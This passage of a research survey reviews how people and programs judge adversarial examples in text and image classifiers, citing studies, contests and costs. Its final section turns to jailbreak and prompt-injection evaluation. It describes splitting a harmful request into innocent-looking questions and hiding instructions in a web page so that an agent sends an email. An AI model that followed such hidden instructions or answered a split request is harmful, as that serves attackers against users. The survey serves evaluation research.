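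The study's questions were also about meaning rather than sentiment, so its result doesn't contradict the 92% that Jin and colleagues reported. A review that mentions a sappy motorbike has lost part of its meaning, whichever label people would give it.

### What label do people give?

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked both questions in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They recruited 378 adults and tested nine attacks that replace words in film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Participants first labelled five altered and five original texts as positive or negative, without seeing two versions of the same text. They later saw other altered texts beside the originals and rated whether each had kept its meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

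| Attack | Original label given | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | – |

TextFooler scored almost as well as unaltered text on labels, but its score for meaning was middling. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack choose replacements with a language model that predicts which words fit a gap. This probably explains their low scores, since "dull" fits most gaps in a film review as well as "great" does.

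The researchers conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of that 28%. Participants could not answer that a text had no clear sentiment, so the 55% for BAE could mean that many reviews now expressed the opposite sentiment, or that many had become unreadable and people were guessing.

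The number of replaced words is the closest equivalent of an L0 norm for text. In this study, replacing more words made texts less clear and more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether people gave the original label, so the number of replacements did not predict whether that label was still correct.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give a much harsher estimate, that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed fail to preserve meaning. They had people judge individual word swaps and then calculated probabilities for whole attacks. This is a stricter test than asking for a review's overall sentiment, because an attack that swaps many words has many chances to include a bad one.

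### The 90% that Adversarial GLUE threw away

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of attacked texts for five language tasks. Five people labelled each example produced by an automatic attack, and the example stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

The paper reports that around 90% of the attacks produced invalid or ambiguous examples, but its breakdown shows that automatic filters removed most of these before people saw them. The filters removed 60% to 80% of all the examples, mainly because they didn't fool other models or because more than 15% of their words had been changed. People rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the remaining examples, about 30% to 40% because the labellers disagreed and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a new label. These two reasons match the ambiguous and deceptive pictures that Bartoldson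 and colleagues found in CIFAR-10.

Misspelling attacks did best. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the misspelling attack scored 0.50 on film reviews before any human filtering. The other four word-level attacks scored between 0.20 and 0.24. A reader notices "fo01ish" at once and still knows what it means, whereas a fluent but wrong synonym can mislead people as well as the model.

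The examples that survived still caused many errors. ELECTRA, one of the models tested, averaged 93.2% on the ordinary tasks and 41.7% on the adversarial ones, which also include examples written by people. Wang and colleagues selected automatic attacks that fooled several models, so the low score overstates how often a typical attack would work. But it shows that language models of that time made many mistakes on texts whose labels people had confirmed.

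### Small edits that are meant to change the label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) did the opposite of an ordinary attack by asking people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. This left 2,440 pairs of reviews.

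The new label comes from the instruction given to the editor, so nobody has to assume that a small change preserves the old label. A model that still gives the old label makes the same kind of mistake as it would on an invariance-based adversarial example, although the editor's changes have no fixed size limit.

| Model | Training reviews | Accuracy, original reviews | Accuracy, revised reviews |
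|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear classifier | Original and revised | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | Original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | Original and revised | 88.5% | 95.1% |

With only two labels, a classifier that gets a revised review wrong gives it the original review's label. The linear classifier did this about half the time. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one, and editors left such words alone because they don't express an opinion. Training on both the original and revised reviews broke these associations, since each word now appeared with both labels. Even without this training, BERT made the error much less often, perhaps because it had already learned from far more text.

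### Rewrites by language models

Morris and colleagues expected better paraphrasing programs to take attacks beyond swapping synonyms, and language models can now rewrite a whole passage. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared rewrites by people and by the language model Llama 3.3. The rewrites were meant to fool a classifier that labels personal stories as truthful or deceptive, and both people and model were instructed to keep the meaning.

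A separate group of 349 people judged whether each rewrite followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. The language model's rewrites scored as well as the originals. People's rewrites scored lower, so the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had found a similar difference for single-word changes, where people's attacks preserved sentiment less well than a program's.

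Among the remaining attacks, the language model made 90.6% of deceptive stories pass as truthful, compared with 52.7% for people. It made only 4.2% of truthful stories pass as deceptive, compared with 52.2% for people. Even after a single rewrite with no instruction to deceive, the classifier labelled 35.4% of the deceptive stories truthful.

Readers can't supply the correct label in this task, because it depends on whether the author was telling the truth. A rewrite inherits the label only if it makes the same claims, and comparing it with a short summary is a weak test of that. One summary is that the author moved house and got a new dog, and a rewrite that invented a breed for the dog would still match it. *Beyond Global Scalars* has a similar limitation. Its three annotators found at least 92% of 300 sampled rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic, but neither quality shows whether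 a person or a machine wrote the text.

Some researchers now also use a language model for the check. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check whether word-swap attacks succeed by altering the original meaning. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes a case in which such a judge could be wrong. A language model inserted terms such as "stock market" into a sports report to turn it into business news, but the text was still about a baseball game and the pitcher Randy Johnson. People who recognise Johnson may ignore the inserted terms, while a model may reconcile them with the baseball content and assign a different label.

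## Can people judge each label directly, with no closeness requirement?

If people label every attacked input themselves, the attacker doesn't need a labelled source image and can start from anything. An unrestricted adversarial example is an input, made with no norm limit, that people label clearly and a model gets wrong. It could be a new photograph, a 3D rendering or a collage. Human labelling covers recognisable images that are too far from any labelled image for label propagation, such as tilted photographs and road signs with graffiti.

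### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with prize money on these terms. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people find very easy. The main rules were:

1. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get the trained model and all its code.
2. The model must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle photographs. It may abstain on the rest.
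3. An attacker may submit any image.
4. At least three people judge the image. The attacker breaks the defence if they all agree that it clearly shows a bird and the model confidently answers "bicycle", or the reverse.
5. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize pool. The other half goes to attackers.

One error is enough because the aim was a model that never makes a confident mistake, not one with a low error rate. Abstaining is acceptable because a system that detects its own uncertainty can do something safer. For example, a home assistant that can't clearly identify the recipient of a spoken message can ask.

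The judges throw out any image without a clear label, so a model can't lose by misclassifying one. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives as examples a bird riding a bicycle, an aerial view of a park and random noise. The labelling oracle would return ⊥ for at least the noise.

Judges say separately whether the image contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle, counting toys and drawings of either. "Definitely yes" means they are also confident no other judge would say no. An image passes this very strict filter only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. The main object must also fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and must not be a toy or a painting.

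Unanimity matters because a majority vote between two options always produces a label, however divided people are. For example, 55% of people call the earlier altered photograph a dog and 45% call it a cat. If three people judge it independently, all three say "dog" with probability $0.55^3$, or about 17%.

Requiring a unanimous vote can still let an ambiguous image through, and a single error loses the contest. Teams could submit ten images a day. If all ten were as ambiguous as that one, the chance that at least one would get three votes for "dog" is about 84%. The option to answer "not sure" would lower that chance, and defenders could appeal to a review board.

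The strictness also limits what winning the contest would prove about a model. Many ordinary photographs show a bird with its tail out of the frame or a branch in front of it. People recognise these birds easily, but the contest excludes such photographs, so a winning model could still make confident mistakes on them.

### What became of the contest

The organisers planned a warm-up with fixed attacks before the contest. Two of the attacks searched for small pixel changes to test images, and the third rotated and shifted the images. All three started from labelled images, so scoring them didn't require new human labels. Brown and colleagues warned that a defence could withstand the two pixel attacks by adding random noise to the image and hiding the model's confidence, without being robust.

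The leaderboard on the project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, scores each model only on the 80% of images where it was most confident. An undefended ImageNet network scored 1.6% and 4.0% against the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on every warm-up test. According to its documentation, *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, they started from an ImageNet network and used adversarial training on the contest's images of birds and bicycles.

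The organisers wrote that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. That note dates from April 2020 and the last code change from September 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a listing in an index of open-source projects. The project page still describes the contest as a future event. The contest apparently never began, so nobody has found out whether a model could last 90 days or whether the judging would have worked.

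*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a different contest, which drew 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams. Programs scored the first two rounds, partly with the perceptual distance LPIPS. In the final, teams attacked 5,000 private photographs. Five people compared each successful image with its source, rated its quality and voted on whether its meaning had changed. An image scored nothing if the majority thought it had.

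This contest had no norm limit, but the judges saw the source image, and both LPIPS and the quality rating rewarded staying close to it. The winning team tried L∞ budgets from 4 to 64 brightness levels and kept the smallest one that fooled a separate group of networks. They went back to a norm because, they explained, nobody has a precise mathematical measure of human perception to optimise.

### Digits made from scratch

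*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* describes attacks that don't use a source image at all. The researchers trained a network $g$ to turn a list of random numbers $z$ and a label $y$ into a new picture of that class. To make a 3 that a classifier $f$ reads as some wrong label $t$, a program adjusts $z$ to lower the sum

$$-\ln f(t \mid g(z,y)) \;-\; \lambda_2 \ln c(y \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big)$$

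The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second uses another classifier, $c$, which was trained alongside the generator and should still label the image a 3. The third keeps $z$ near a random starting point $z^0$, so the program doesn't produce the same picture every time. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms. The search still has a closeness limit, but it applies to the generator's random numbers rather than to pixels.

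People may not see a 3 when the generator was meant to draw one, so five people recruited online labelled each picture, and the majority's answer became its label. They could also answer that the picture showed no valid digit. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time. The researchers chose digits and the gender of faces because they expected datasets such as CIFAR-10 to be more ambiguous.

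The researchers first attacked two certified MNIST defences. For each digit, they made 1,000 pictures that the model misclassified. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures for one defence and 88.8% for the other, but in only 48.3% and 57.3% of the pictures meant to show a 1. Without the human check, the researchers would have counted every picture as a mistake by the model, and they would have been wrong about roughly half of the 1s.

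The paper reports these success rates alongside the defences' certificates, which guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause errors on at most 35% and 5.8% of digits. A certificate limits the share of source images that an attacker could exploit, whereas the 88.8% is the share of already misclassified pictures whose intended label people confirmed. The 88.8% therefore measures how well the generator keeps the label, not how often the model fails. The researchers also note that they haven't broken the certified defences, whose guarantees don't cover pictures outside the ball.

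Adversarial training didn't stop the attack either. People confirmed the labels of 85.2% of the pictures that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified. Most other models classified the confirmed pictures correctly, and a network of the same design without adversarial training got 95.1% of them right. So these digits weren't especially hard to read, and the mistakes were largely specific to the attacked network.

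When people saw an artificial digit beside a real MNIST digit, they picked out the artificial one 76.8% of the time for the first certified defence and 78.2% for the second, where guessing would give 50%. They picked out ordinary attacks 92.9% and 87.6% of the time when the attacks' budgets were large enough to roughly match the artificial digits' success rate.

### SCOOTER's test of whether people notice

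Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that earlier papers had rarely tested unrestricted attacks on people with enough care to support statistical conclusions. They wrote a stricter definition and a standard procedure for testing it. Their definition starts from a source image $x$ that has one correct label and that the model classifies correctly. The attacker may change it in any way that isn't defined by a pixel norm. The result $x^*$ is an unrestricted adversarial example if:

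1. people's most common label for $x^*$ is the same as for $x$;
2. the model gives $x^*$ a different label;
3. people's average rating of how real the images look, $R$, is nearly the same for altered and original images: $|\mathbb{E}[R(x^*)] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]| \le \Delta$.

The third condition again requires that people not notice the change. A photograph of a bird with absurd colours could break a defence in the bird-or-bicycle contest, but it wouldn't meet this definition. Pictures made from scratch don't meet it either, because they have no source image.

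The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, at about £9 an hour. Participants had to use a computer, speak fluent English and report that they weren't colour-blind. They then had to pass two tests:

- **Colour vision:** they had to answer correctly for all five pictures of the kind opticians use, where a digit is visible only to people who can tell certain colours apart. One picture had no digit.
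- **Understanding the task:** they had to find the altered image in at least five of six pairs.

Those who passed rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images served as attention checks, and failing two of them disqualified a participant. For the first attack, 128 people started and 74 gave usable ratings. Of the others, 17 failed the colour test despite reporting normal colour vision, 16 failed the second test, five failed the attention checks, and the rest left or had technical problems.

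Altogether, 346 people rated six attacks on an ImageNet network adversarially trained at 4/255. Three attacks changed colours, and three used diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. A seventh study, with 50 more people, tested a version of the method that had won the 2021 contest.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the model | Rating, attacked images | Rating, real photographs |
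|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | shifts all the colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | recolours some regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | recolours regions with colours from real scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | version of the 2021 winner | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 |

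Fazlija and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.2 points. The smallest difference in the table is about 1 point, so none of the attacks came close to passing. The least noticeable attacks also fooled the model least often. The poor ratings may be partly due to the choice of a robust network, since fooling it may take bigger changes than fooling the ordinary networks in earlier papers.

The researchers never asked participants what the pictures showed, so they didn't test the first condition. This matters most for ACA, which they say produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble their sources, usually with the main object drawn abstractly. More than half of the ACA images that participants rated also fooled all four other networks the researchers tried, compared with 1.4% for SemAdv. Either ACA finds mistakes that many networks share, or its pictures no longer show the original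 object. Asking participants to name the object would have settled the question.

### Can a program replace the judges?

Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate the images on the same scale. It recognised 95.8% of the real photographs as real and caught 94.7% of the NCF images, but only 61.4% of the ACA images and 29.5% of the AdvPP images. On average, it rated the AdvPP images as probably real, while people leaned towards calling them modified. GPT-4o can cheaply reject crude attacks, but it was least reliable on the attack that people also found hardest to spot.

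Standard measures of image quality did worse. Taken together, they ranked NCF first of the six attacks in the main study, although people gave it the lowest rating. Of 15 measures that compare an altered image with its source, even the best overall rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings.

### What human judging costs

A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215, including payments to people who fail the screening, compared with about $4.90 for GPT-4o. With 50 participants rating 100 images each, each human rating costs roughly 4p. If a label costs about the same, three labels for each of the 10,000 attacked images in a CIFAR-10 test would cost around £1,300 per model. A leaderboard could afford that, and could save money by checking only the images the model got wrong, as Bartoldson and colleagues did.

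At the same price, one label for each of the 5.5 million images in a typical run of adversarial training would cost nearly £240,000. At SCOOTER's average of 6.8 seconds per image, the labelling would take people more than 10,000 hours. Training would also have to pause repeatedly for the labels, because each new batch of attacked images depends on what the network has just learned.

Human judging is also too slow to use during an attack, which may test thousands of small adjustments before it finds an error. The bird-or-bicycle contest allowed only ten submissions a day because people had to check each one. In practice, attackers use an automatic substitute for human judgment during the search and show people only the results. The attack that produced the handmade-looking digits used a generator, and the winner of the 2021 contest used an L∞ limit. People can reject a bad image, but they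 see only images that the substitute allows, so a model may make many clear mistakes that no attack of this kind would find.

Judges also disagree with each other, and each way of handling this has a drawback. Requiring a unanimous label discards images that are hard but readable, while a majority vote can give a definite label to an image that divides people. Choosing an easy task, such as telling birds from bicycles, avoids the problem, but the result is weak evidence about a model that has to tell 1,000 classes apart. Many people couldn't reliably name some of those classes even in unaltered photographs.

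Without the closeness requirement, robustness can't be certified, because a proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers and no formula defines "every image that people would unanimously call a bird." The contest instead accepted 90 days without a successful attack as evidence of robustness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many people try and how skilled they are. Scores are also harder to compare, since without a common set of source images and a common perturbation budget, it isn't clear what the denominator of a failure rate would be.

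Human judging lets researchers measure true-label error directly, at least on the images an attack finds, so they know the errors they count are real. It also exposed mistakes on readable digits that the certificates could never have covered. It seems well worth £1,300 for checking a benchmark's results.

### When the output has to be judged

A jailbreak has no source label to copy, so people or programs have to judge the language model's output. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes success harder to define than it was for images. Researchers first searched the output for set phrases, then used language models as judges, but many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it's harmless. A defence can also score almost perfectly by filtering outputs with a program similar to the judge, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

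Asking people to judge each label directly doesn't solve the problem. The correct label for a picture of a bird is, by definition, the one people agree on. But whether instructions for a bomb would work depends on chemistry, and Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge have a hard time judging this.

It's also unclear what should count as an attack. If someone types in a harmful passage and asks a model to repeat it, the output is harmful but contains nothing new. A model can also avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request. The bird-or-bicycle contest prevented the equivalent strategy with its 80% rule, but a general-purpose assistant has no single test set on which to require 80%.

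Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because harmful text is wrong in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same knowledge in many ways. An attacker can split a harmful request into several questions that each look innocent, so that no single answer is clearly harmful.

Success is easier to check for some prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. If the instructions tell the agent to send an email, a program can check whether it sent one, without a source label or a judge. But building a realistic set of tools and tasks for the agent takes a lot of work. The attacker can also still write anything, so a certificate isn't possible here either.

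Rando and colleagues want researchers to keep studying realistic attacks, which can reveal dangers even when nobody can measure them precisely. But for scientific progress, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, like the one the ε-ball provided for images. Their examples include jailbreaks that may add only a prefix of fixed length, or make only limited changes to a sentence. Such limits would let researchers compare attacks and defences on equal terms, but someone would still have to decide whether each answer was harmful.
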